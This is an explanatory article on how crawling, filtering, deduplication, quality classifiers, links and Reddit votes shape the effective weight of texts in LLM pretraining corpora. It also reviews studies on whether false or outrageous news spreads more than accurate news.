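# Popularity versus credibility as signals when weighting training data

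## How some texts come to count more than others in training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model in stages. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, it learns to make these predictions from a huge collection of text, its corpus. Most of the text in a typical corpus comes from the public web, and a current corpus can run to several trillion tokens.

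Crawlers fetch only some web pages, filters discard most of what the crawlers collect, and corpus builders repeat their preferred sources several times in training. Some of these choices depend on how much attention a page gets, measured by how many sites link to it or how many readers voted for it. Evidence about accuracy, such as the retraction of a scientific paper, is separate, and a text can get a lot of attention despite strong evidence that it is inaccurate.

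### The training objective

At each position in the corpus the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training pushes down a number called the loss, which depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

loss = average over the corpus of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out what would make the average as low as possible. For a model that could represent any function at all, the answer is the corpus's own frequencies:

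p(next token | context) = (times the context occurs followed by that token) / (times the context occurs)

Suppose a corpus contains the words "The bridge opened in" 100 times, followed 80 times by 1932 and 20 times by 1934. The loss is lowest when the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.8 and 1934 a probability of 0.2, whichever year is right. The loss also doesn't depend on how important each token is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists among the method's limitations that the objective "weights every token equally". Under such an objective, a text counts for more by appearing more often.

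Real models only approximate this ideal. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training corpus, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.0056 or less for a fifth of the sampled contexts, and agreement generally improved with model size. The frequency of a context also made a large difference. In the tenth of contexts that the largest model matched best, the median context occurred about 22,000 times in the corpus, compared with twice in the worst-matched tenth. However, many of the well-matched contexts were code and page templates, which have only one likely continuation, so the result is weaker evidence about facts than it first appears. The models also matched some very frequent contexts badly when many different continuations were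 possible.

Frequency also does not fully determine which version a model favors when true and false versions compete. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found that models modestly preferred correct answers to random errors, but not to errors that followed a consistent false rule. Frequency still matters, and *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the unequal frequency of facts in the corpus as a primary source of hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false statements.

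### From web page to training token

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages but leaves out those behind a login, including much of social media. A post that millions of people share on a closed platform therefore tends to reach a corpus through the open pages that quote it.

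Each monthly crawl is a partial sample of the web. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) estimate that each crawl covers 2 to 3 billion addresses. Their statistical model of five years of crawls splits the web's domains into a stable, well-linked core of about 40%, which every crawl captures, and a shifting remainder, which crawls capture only some of the time. The core makes up a larger share of any one crawl than of the web the crawler draws on. Filtering a crawl later cannot restore the pages it missed.

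Common Crawl chooses what to fetch mainly by how central a site is in the network of links, but a site's centrality has little to do with how useful its pages are for training. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared coverage with the share of each site's pages that pass a quality filter, across 5.7 million sites, and found a correlation of −0.08. He estimates that one crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched at addresses it had already discovered, a disproportionate number of them from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones.

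Site owners also influence what gets collected, through a file called robots.txt that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI-related crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites. The gap is recent. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI-related crawler. Corpora that draw on a decade of older crawls are therefore less affected than future ones will be.

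Filtering comes next, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open model, describes it in unusual detail. The builders began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They removed spam and adult sites by address, then documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or internally repetitive, and then everything without English text. That left 38.8 billion documents. These rules depend on a document's form, language and address, not on whether its claims are true, so they remove a careful correction that exists only in Portuguese along with the spam.

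Removing duplicates cut the collection again, to 9.7 billion documents. Exact copies alone made up 67% of what had survived the filters. The builders then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version of each. This may favour a corrected article over its earlier version, but it may equally favour an uncorrected copy that was crawled later. Two hundred pages that tell the same story in different words all stay, because this kind of software treats them as different documents. The builders also note that removing copies discards a weak sign of quality, since prior work had found that how often a document is duplicated is loosely related to how good it is. They later put some repetition back deliberately.

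After these steps, builders decide how much of each source to use and how often to repeat it. In the classic case, GPT-3, the builders deliberately did not draw the 300 billion training tokens in proportion to each source's size.

| Source in GPT-3's mixture | Passes | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (English) | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
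| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

GPT-3 trained on less than half of its Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia more than three times, so a sentence in Wikipedia received nearly eight times as much training as a sentence in the average filtered web page. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that the builders viewed some sources as higher in quality and accepted a little overfitting in exchange for training on them more. WebText2 had a similar advantage. It consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), so votes directly affected which pages received the extra training.

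Newer mixtures favor different texts. In *Olmo 3*, dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives about 0.7 passes for Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 0.55 for web pages, and 4.5 for a collection of mathematical web pages. Wikipedia's earlier advantage over web pages has nearly disappeared here. The builders chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks. The figure for web pages is an average, because a quality classifier (a model that scores documents) ranked the text on each topic, and the ranking determined how often the text was used. In the example the builders give, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

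Repetition can also be accidental. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small open model, could include the same web page twice even though it used all its sources at the same rate. Two of those sources are separately filtered selections of web pages, and the overlap between them was not removed, so a page that passed both filters could appear in each.

### Effective weight

All these stages combine into one quantity, the effective weight of a claim, meaning how much training it receives by the end:

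effective weight = pages × chance of being crawled × chance of being kept × number of passes

"Kept" covers both filtering and removing duplicates. To see how the factors interact, suppose a false claim appears on 200 pages, mostly on low-grade sites. Half of the pages are crawled, a tenth of those are kept, and each kept page is used once in training. The correction appears on only 5 pages. These are just as likely to be crawled, but they have a 0.6 chance of being kept, and they come from a source that the builders repeat three times.

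- False claim: 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 10
- Correction: 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 4.5

On the open web the false claim leads by 40 to 1. In training it leads by about 2 to 1. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false version 69% of the probability instead of 98%, at least where the two texts share the same wording up to the disputed point. (Corrections often do not, since they tend to restate the error before denying it.)

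Small changes to the assumptions can change the result a lot. If the sites with the correction block crawlers and its chance of being crawled falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its weight drops to 0.9 and the false claim outweighs it 11 to 1. If instead the 200 pages are word-for-word copies of one article, removing duplicates leaves at most one copy, and the correction outweighs the false claim. How widely a claim has spread is therefore a poor guide to its weight unless we also know how it spread.

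The formula simplifies in two ways. It multiplies averages, but the pages that are easier to find may also be more likely to pass the filters, so an exact figure would require calculating the product for each page and adding the results. It also counts a seventh pass over a document as much as the first, although returns diminish rapidly after a handful of repetitions.

### Prevalence, popularity, credibility and text quality

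Discussions of training data often conflate four properties that can differ in practice. *Prevalence* is how often a claim or text occurs in a corpus, including copies and paraphrases. A *popularity signal* measures the attention a text has received, such as links, votes, shares or citation counts. A *credibility signal* is evidence about whether a text or its source is accurate, such as a retraction or a reliability rating. *Text quality*, as corpus builders use the phrase, is the score that a quality classifier assigns. Ostendorff defines it as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark results. The classifiers also disagree with one another. The scores of one widely used classifier had a correlation of −0.06 with the quality filter in his study.

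A medical paper retracted for fabricated data can still score well on popularity, prevalence and text quality. It may have thousands of citations, its abstract may appear on dozens of indexing sites, and a classifier may score its prose highly. Only the retraction counts against it, and the retraction notice is often on a different page from the paper.

Researchers do not always separate popularity from credibility. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) broadly defines a credibility signal as a small unit of information used as evidence in judging credibility. It distinguishes signals in a text's content from signals in its context, such as the domain's reputation and the number of shares. Shares would be evidence of accuracy if accurate texts were shared more, but this needs to be tested, and a definition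 that already treats shares as evidence of credibility makes it hard to test.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, separate credibility from popularity more sharply. They had a language model answer 19 questions about the text of a news article, such as whether it offers evidence, cites experts or has a sensational headline. They left out engagement figures such as shares, partly because those exist only once a story has spread. In all four of their datasets, the answers to 12 of the 19 questions were strongly associated with whether an article was true. But one of the 19 questions is whether other reputable outlets have reported the story. This still measures attention, in this case from institutions, and it counts against a true report that only a small local paper has carried.

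The rest of the subject depends on two questions. The first is whether attention, through its effects on crawling, filtering and repetition, gives sensational or flawed material more effective weight than its accuracy warrants. The second is whether credibility signals can correct the weighting without institutional bias, meaning without giving equally accurate texts different weight because of their source's standing, language, region or politics.

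## How links, votes and classifiers carry popularity into a corpus

Corpus builders usually reward popularity without intending to, mostly because links and votes are easy to count and nobody can read billions of pages. Links influence which pages Common Crawl fetches. Corpus builders have used Reddit votes to select pages directly and to choose training examples for some quality classifiers. Copying also gives a text extra weight, unless deduplication software removes the copies.

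### Links and the crawl

Common Crawl publishes two measures of how well linked a site is. The first, harmonic centrality, depends on how easily a reader could reach the site from everywhere else. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes it as reachability from all other sites, weighted by inverse distance. As a formula:

harmonic centrality of v = sum, over every other site u, of 1 / d(u, v)

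Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links a reader has to follow to get from u to v. A site that links directly to v adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

PageRank gives more credit for links from sites that have a high PageRank themselves:

PageRank of v = (1 − c)/N + c × sum, over every site u that links to v, of PageRank(u) / (number of sites u links to)

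N is the number of sites and c is a constant, usually 0.85. A site's PageRank is the share of time a reader would spend there if they clicked links at random but jumped to a random site 15% of the time.

Suppose the web has four sites. A newspaper links to a video platform and to a research archive. The video platform links to the newspaper. The archive and a blog each link only to the video platform, and nobody links to the blog.

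| Site | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Video platform | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0.39 |
| Newspaper | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 | 0.37 |
| Research archive | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 | 0.20 |
| Blog | 0 | 0.04 |

The newspaper and the archive have similar harmonic centrality, but the newspaper has almost twice the PageRank because it receives all the credit that the video platform passes on, while the archive receives only half of what the newspaper passes on. Neither formula accounts for what the pages contain, so if the newspaper linked to a video to debunk it, the link would still count in full. A single link from the newspaper to the blog would raise the blog's harmonic centrality from 0 to 1.83, level with the archive.

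*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes SEO consultants who use the published scores to compare their clients' sites with competitors' sites and to decide where to seek links. Burns, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, adds that one link from a site deep in the web's core could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens of links from isolated sites. A high score may therefore partly reflect money spent on getting links.

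Rankings also depend heavily on the measure used. *BUbiNG* (2016) ranks the sites in a 2015 crawl in several ways. By the number of sites linking in, radio.de and its sister sites in other countries took nine of the top ten places, each with about 139,000 links. The similar totals suggest that mostly the same sites linked to all nine. By harmonic centrality, the leaders were YouTube's short-link address, several European Union sites, the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. This list is more sensible, but it still reflects prominence rather than accuracy.

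Common Crawl sets its crawling priorities by harmonic centrality, visiting higher-scoring sites more often. According to Burns, the top domains include Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. He reasons that sites crawled more often appear more often in the monthly archives, and so get more weight in training data. That doesn't follow for every site, because much of Facebook is behind a login, and removing duplicates can cancel the effect of repeated visits.

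The priorities also tend to perpetuate themselves. Common Crawl builds its map of links from its own crawls, so it doesn't count links on pages that the crawler never fetched. Ostendorff compared the rankings in one release with those in later ones, up to about 15 months apart, and found rank correlations of 0.85 or higher, so a site that starts with few links is likely to keep a low priority. However, the crawler had already fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites in his data, so priority matters mainly for the remaining sites and for pages that the crawler hasn't yet discovered.

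### Votes as a way of choosing pages

Votes had their most direct effect in WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024), WebText excluded Wikipedia and included only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. GPT-3's WebText2 kept the same threshold.

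This was a yes-or-no test. It treated a page from a post with 3 karma the same as one from a post with 30,000, so it did not favour viral pages over mildly popular ones. It excluded everything that Reddit users had never posted or had ignored. The votes were also for the post rather than the linked page. People can upvote a link for its headline without opening it, or because the page is absurd and they want others to laugh at it.

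Hardly any recent open corpus selects pages this way. Ostendorff, reviewing current methods in October 2026, lists only two signals of this general kind in production: domain blocklists and collections that start from links shared on social media. Votes now influence corpora mainly through classifiers.

### What quality classifiers count as good text

To build a quality classifier, a corpus builder usually collects one set of documents they consider good and another of ordinary web pages, then trains a small model to tell them apart. The model scores every page in the crawl by estimating the probability that the page belongs with the good set. Its only input is the page's text, without votes or links, but if votes determined the good set, it gives high scores to pages that resemble what voters liked.

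GPT-3's filter worked like this. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the good set consisted of WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the ordinary set was unfiltered Common Crawl. The builders did not simply cut off everything below a certain score. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly yields small values and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if

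random number > 1 − score

With the setting they used (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page works out as (2 − score)⁻⁹:

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% |

In GPT-3's quality filter, a page that scored 0.9 was about 16 times as likely to survive as one that scored 0.5. The builders wanted to keep a few pages unlike the filter's examples of good text, and it kept only a few. Reddit votes affected the weighting of GPT-3's training data in two ways. They determined which pages entered WebText2, and they helped define the score used to filter every other web page. The builders removed WebText pages from their Common Crawl text, so the same page shouldn't have gained from both.

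Others copied the method but relied more heavily on Reddit. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) notes that OpenAI had released neither the data nor the classifier, so that study used OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, as its good set. *The Pile* (2021), a widely used open corpus, did the same for its web pages. Its builders chose OpenWebText2 alone after finding that using their whole corpus as the good set made little difference to the scores. They also chose a looser setting (α = 3), which kept 24% of pages, while GPT-3's setting would have kept 6%.

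A newer classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project that tests ways of selecting training data while holding everything else fixed. Half of the 200,000 documents in its good set come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses. The other half come from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The builders paired each question with its top-scoring answer, choosing the longer one in a tie. They required at least three comments, with the best scoring at least 5. The ordinary set was 200,000 random web pages. The classifier is very simple and uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The builders keep the top 10% of pages.

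Unlike WebText's voters, ELI5 readers voted on the text itself, so they had at least seen it. But they came to the forum because they did not know the answer, so they were poorly placed to spot a mistake in a fluent answer.

How much the votes contribute to the classifier's success is unclear. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on pages chosen by classifiers with different sets of good examples, then compared the models on a benchmark average called Core, where random guessing scores 0. The ELI5 and OpenHermes set scored 41.0, a mixture like GPT-3's scored 37.5, Wikipedia 35.7 and OpenWebText2 34.7. OpenWebText2, the lowest-scoring set, came from upvoted links, but upvoted answers made up half of the highest-scoring set. The gain probably owes more to the question-and-answer format than to the votes, although this comparison changed both at once. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification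 for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) also stresses that the classifier scores this format above encyclopedic or book-style prose.

The score also seems to measure something cruder than good explanation. Ostendorff found that the classifier's median score was 0.29 for non-English sites and 0.0005 for English ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score means a good page. This does little direct harm in an English-only corpus, which removes most non-English text before it reaches the classifier.

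FineWeb-Edu selects pages with a classifier instead of votes. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They told it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge because it otherwise tended to favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, applied it to their whole 15-trillion-token corpus, and kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which came to about 1.3 trillion tokens.

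The FineWeb-Edu filter shifted the corpus away from social media. Models trained on the unfiltered pages were better at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and Gab, while models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. Votes don't define what the filter selects for, but popularity can still enter indirectly, because links helped direct the crawl that collected the pages and because Llama 3 was itself trained on web text.

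| Filter | What it takes as good text | Popularity in the good set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | WebText, Wikipedia, books | Reddit votes on links, for the WebText part |
| *The Pile* | OpenWebText2 | Reddit votes on links, for all of it |
| DCLM | ELI5 answers, synthetic instructions | Reddit votes on answers, for half of it |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages a language model rates as educational | None directly |

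Open projects in 2026 still rely on the last two. The open model documented in *EngGPT2* (2026) takes its educational web text from FineWeb-Edu and also uses a collection of mathematical pages selected by a similar classifier. The DCLM classifier is now a standard baseline for new selection methods. Ostendorff describes small, fast classifiers trained on reference texts as the prevailing choice. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus combines three classifiers and sorts pages into five quality tiers, and IBM's GneissWeb uses classifiers for particular topics. Since these classifiers take only the text as input, the main question about them is who or what chose the reference texts.

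None of the four good sets in the table was chosen by checking whether the documents were true. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI judged GPT-3's filter by how well models predicted varied text unlike their training data. The builders of the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers used benchmark results, which don't even match people's judgments of which documents are useful. Li and colleagues asked 16 students and professors of AI to judge whether about 500 web pages would be useful for training. The filter that agreed with them most used a language model to answer questions about each page, but it produced a worse model than several simple classifiers that agreed with them less.

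### Copies and paraphrases

People copy popular texts as well as linking to them and voting for them, and each copy can become another training document. Removing duplicates limits this, but the usual methods detect repeated wording rather than repeated claims.

FineWeb uses a common technique called MinHash. The software breaks each document into all its sequences of five consecutive words and compares the sets of sequences:

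similarity J = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the software computes 112 short fingerprints for each document. For each fingerprint, the chance that two documents match equals their similarity, J. The software divides the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 match in at least one group. The chance of catching a pair is therefore 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, or about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9.

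"The city closed the bridge in March after engineers found cracks in two of its piers" makes the same claim as "Engineers discovered cracks in two piers, so the city shut the bridge in March." The two sentences share no five-word sequence, so their similarity is 0 and both stay in the corpus. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the weight of a press release that sites paste unchanged much more than the weight of a rumour that people retell in their own words.

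Corrections have the opposite problem, because they are often too similar to the original. Suppose 99 sites carry a 500-word article with a wrong date and one site carries a version with the date corrected. Changing one word affects only five sequences, so the similarity is about 0.98, and all 100 pages end up in one group of duplicates. Penedo and colleagues keep one page from each group at random, so the page they keep has a 99% chance of carrying the wrong date, the same as that version's share of the pages before deduplication.

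Software that compares meaning could catch paraphrases. Li and colleagues tried a method that represents each document as a list of numbers reflecting its content, groups similar documents and discards those too close together. They dropped it because their Core score fell slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1, and the method required too much computation to run on the full corpus. They instead removed any document if more than 80% of its 13-token sequences had already appeared, which does not catch a thorough rewrite either.

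Even exact copies can survive, because builders frequently remove duplicates only within parts of a corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, working backwards from the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and barely improved the resulting model. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertising and lists of keywords. Pages that reappear across crawls are often decent, so removing them from an old crawl leaves behind the junk that appeared only once. They got better results by deduplicating each crawl separately, and they built FineWeb that way.

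A page that stays online unchanged can therefore appear in FineWeb up to 96 times, once for each crawl that captured it. Burns's point about frequent crawling applies to a corpus built this way, because if a well-linked site gets into more of the monthly archives, it also gets more copies into the corpus. This mostly doesn't happen in a corpus such as *Olmo 3*'s, whose builders removed copies across all crawls before deciding what to repeat. No one appears to have measured how large an advantage frequent crawling gives a site.

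The DCLM corpus also contains many near-copies. Its builders split the data into 100 parts and removed duplicates within each. When they later ran a MinHash search across the whole corpus, it marked 85% of the documents for removal, or an average of six or seven near-copies of each distinct document. (The two methods define duplicates differently, so the first was never meant to remove some of that 85%.) The corpus still produced strong models, and Li and colleagues question whether moderate duplication harms benchmark scores. But duplication could matter quite a lot for the balance between true and false versions of a story, if the corpus has seven copies of one and a single copy of the other.

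### Tests of links as a selection signal

Li and colleagues tested whether selecting text from well-linked sites produces better models. They sorted web pages into five equal groups by the PageRank of their site and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. These models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on Core. A model trained on a random sample of all the pages scored higher, at 27.8, most likely because variety helps and selecting by PageRank reduces it.

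Ostendorff reached a similar result without training models. He simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. When it visited sites in order of harmonic centrality, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as in random order, depending on the classifier. With perfect knowledge of each site, it would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering sites by centrality also cut the number of domain endings, such as .uk or .org, from 422 to 223. Among English-language sites, centrality had a correlation of 0.24 with the FineWeb-Edu score, which is too weak to be much use for choosing pages.

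The most favourable result for links comes from *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026), which describes a method called WebGraphMix. A PageRank-style measure did not work, so the researchers turned to others, mainly betweenness centrality, which counts how often a site lies on the shortest path between two other sites. The most central sites include Facebook, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn, with Wikipedia some way behind. The peripheral sites include a small theatre company's site and a personal writing blog. The researchers trained models on pages from the central sites, the peripheral sites or both, and averaged accuracy over 23 tasks.

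| Training text | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Central sites only | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Peripheral sites only | 31.6% | 40.0% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| DCLM quality score only | 34.5% | 42.3% |
| Half and half, with quality score | 34.5% or less | 43.8% |

In the larger model, mixing the two extremes beat uniform sampling by 1.6 points, and adding the quality score brought the total gain to 4 points. Badoni and colleagues conclude that central and peripheral sites teach complementary skills. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. In the smaller model, the same half-and-half mixture did a point worse than uniform sampling, and only one of the six mixtures beat it, by 0.1 points. They suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit. In the larger model, more than half of the 1.6-point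 gain comes from three of the 23 tasks: multiple-choice common-sense questions, completing sequences of brackets, and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the mixture did worse than uniform sampling (13.0% against 15.3%), and central sites alone did worse still (10.1%).

The experiment does not support a preference for popular sites. Training on central sites alone gave lower scores than training on a uniform sample at both sizes, and the successful mixture takes half of its text from sites that hardly anyone links to.

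*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) went further. Its crawler still finds new pages through links, but the number of links to a page no longer affects its place in the queue. The simulated crawler starts from 10,000 random pages, follows their links and queues each new page by its DCLM quality score. It then takes the 10,000 highest-scoring pages, follows their links, and repeats the process until it has 20 million pages. The simulation ran on a stored collection of 900 million English pages, and the researchers trained a 411-million-parameter model on the pages it selected.

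A model trained on pages from a crawler that put the most-linked pages first reached 69.5% of the performance of a model trained on an ideal selection, drawn from the best-scoring tenth of the whole collection. Choosing pages at random reached 78.1%, and Craw4LLM reached 95.3%. Craw4LLM works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. The paper extrapolates that the crawler favoring the most-linked pages would have needed to fetch nearly five times as many pages to match it.

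This result comes from a simulation in which the link-based crawler counted incoming links, whereas Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, and no one has tried the method on the live web. The score that replaces links also comes from a classifier, and half of that classifier's good examples are upvoted Reddit answers. Yu and colleagues therefore removed one popularity signal but unintentionally let another influence which pages are crawled. If Common Crawl adopted the method, pages unlike a popular explanation would be missing from the archive, and later filtering could not recover them.

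Another limitation of all these tests is that they measure what a trained model can do, not whether the documents were accurate. The 23 tasks include finishing sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to, answering questions about a given passage and recalling facts for school science questions. A false claim in the training text lowers the score only if a question depends on it. Li and colleagues also report results on a longer list of 53 tasks, which includes 219 questions on popular misconceptions, but that task makes up less than a fiftieth of the average. A selection method could therefore make a model noticeably more likely to repeat false claims about medicine or history while barely changing these averages.

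## Whether widely shared and widely cited material is less accurate

Rewarding popularity distorts a corpus only if inaccurate texts attract more attention than accurate ones. Researchers have tested this for news on social media and for citations between scientific papers. They have studied links much less, and training corpora very little. Most of the evidence concerns claims that somebody had a reason to check, so it is hard to extend to ordinary web pages.

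### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known study is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They looked for reply tweets that linked to verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They traced each reply to the tweet it answered and collected all of that tweet's retweets. A tweet and its retweets form a cascade, and the same rumour can start many cascades if people post it independently. The data covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, spread by around 3 million people.

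Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours spread further on Twitter than true ones. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false rumours had fewer followers and tweeted less, so well-connected accounts don't explain the gap. After adjusting for such differences between the original posters, the researchers estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts sped up true and false rumours about equally.

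The researchers suggest novelty as one explanation, but do not claim that it caused the retweets. False rumours differed more from the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days than true rumours did, and replies to them contained more words expressing surprise and disgust. Replies to true rumours contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

A bigger concern is that the "true" group contains very little routine reporting. Fact-checkers pick claims that are in doubt, so the group consists of rumours that turned out to be right. Vosoughi and colleagues partly addressed this by having three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The results were nearly identical, so the fact-checkers' choices are unlikely to have produced the original result. But rumour-detection software had picked out the second sample,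 so it did not include routine reporting either.

In the paper, a larger fraction of true rumours than false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, meaning that over 1,000 people had posted them independently. The paper also mentions an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours received more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study inconclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news grew after 2013. Independent posts could matter more to a corpus than long chains of retweets, because a separate account of the same story often adds new text and a retweet adds none.

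### Matching cascades by size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they contain. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) gives the example of two stories, one true and one false, that each reached 100 people and spread in indistinguishable patterns. The method can detect differences, since it did find them between videos, images, news and petitions. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily each person passes the story on.

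This matters for popularity signals because small differences in infectiousness produce large differences in share counts. Suppose each person who shares a story prompts R others to share it on average, with R below 1. The expected number of people sharing it is then

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each person who shares a true story leads an average of 0.5 others to share it, the expected total is 2 sharers, including the first. If that average is 70% higher for a false story, at 0.85, the expected total is 6.7. A 1.7-fold difference per person therefore becomes a 3.3-fold difference in total. Weighting pages by raw share counts would carry this larger difference into the corpus. A low yes-or-no threshold, such as WebText's, would carry over less of it.

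Claims about the cascades' depth and breadth are also uncertain, because Twitter's data credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who saw the story from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, rebuilt 40,839 of the same cascades under nine sets of assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically shared less than a fifth of their links. The finding that false rumours reached more people is unaffected, because a cascade's size is a count of users and needs no reconstruction.

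DeVerna and colleagues also excluded 84,221 cascades that had no retweets, about two-thirds of the original data. The large differences therefore come from the minority of rumour tweets that spread.

### Outrage and negative headlines

People may share false stories because the stories are upsetting, in which case accurate but upsetting stories should also be shared more. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, using about 1.06 million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments. In the social media data, they identified misinformation by the outlet's reliability rating, so an accurate article from a low-rated outlet counted as misinformation.

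Links to low-rated outlets provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high, depending on the dataset. Links that provoked more outrage also tended to be shared more, for both kinds of outlet. On Facebook, this association was somewhat stronger for low-rated outlets, but on Twitter, the kind of outlet with the stronger association varied across the three comparisons.

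In one experiment, 730 Americans each saw 20 headlines that fact-checkers had individually judged true or false. The researchers chose the headlines so that half of the true ones and half of the false ones provoked a lot of outrage, and the rest provoked little. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, but about equally willing to share true and false ones. In the other experiment, 745 people rated the true headlines as more accurate on average, and outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false. So people can often recognise a false headline, but that doesn't necessarily stop them from sharing it. These experiments measured intentions with a small set of headlines. They don't contradict the Twitter result, because if false stories are more often outrageous outside the experiments, they will get more shares even if being false doesn't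 itself make people more willing to share them.

Studies of negative wording separate sensationalism from accuracy more clearly. The website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Because each trial compared headlines for the same story, the story's accuracy cannot explain the difference.

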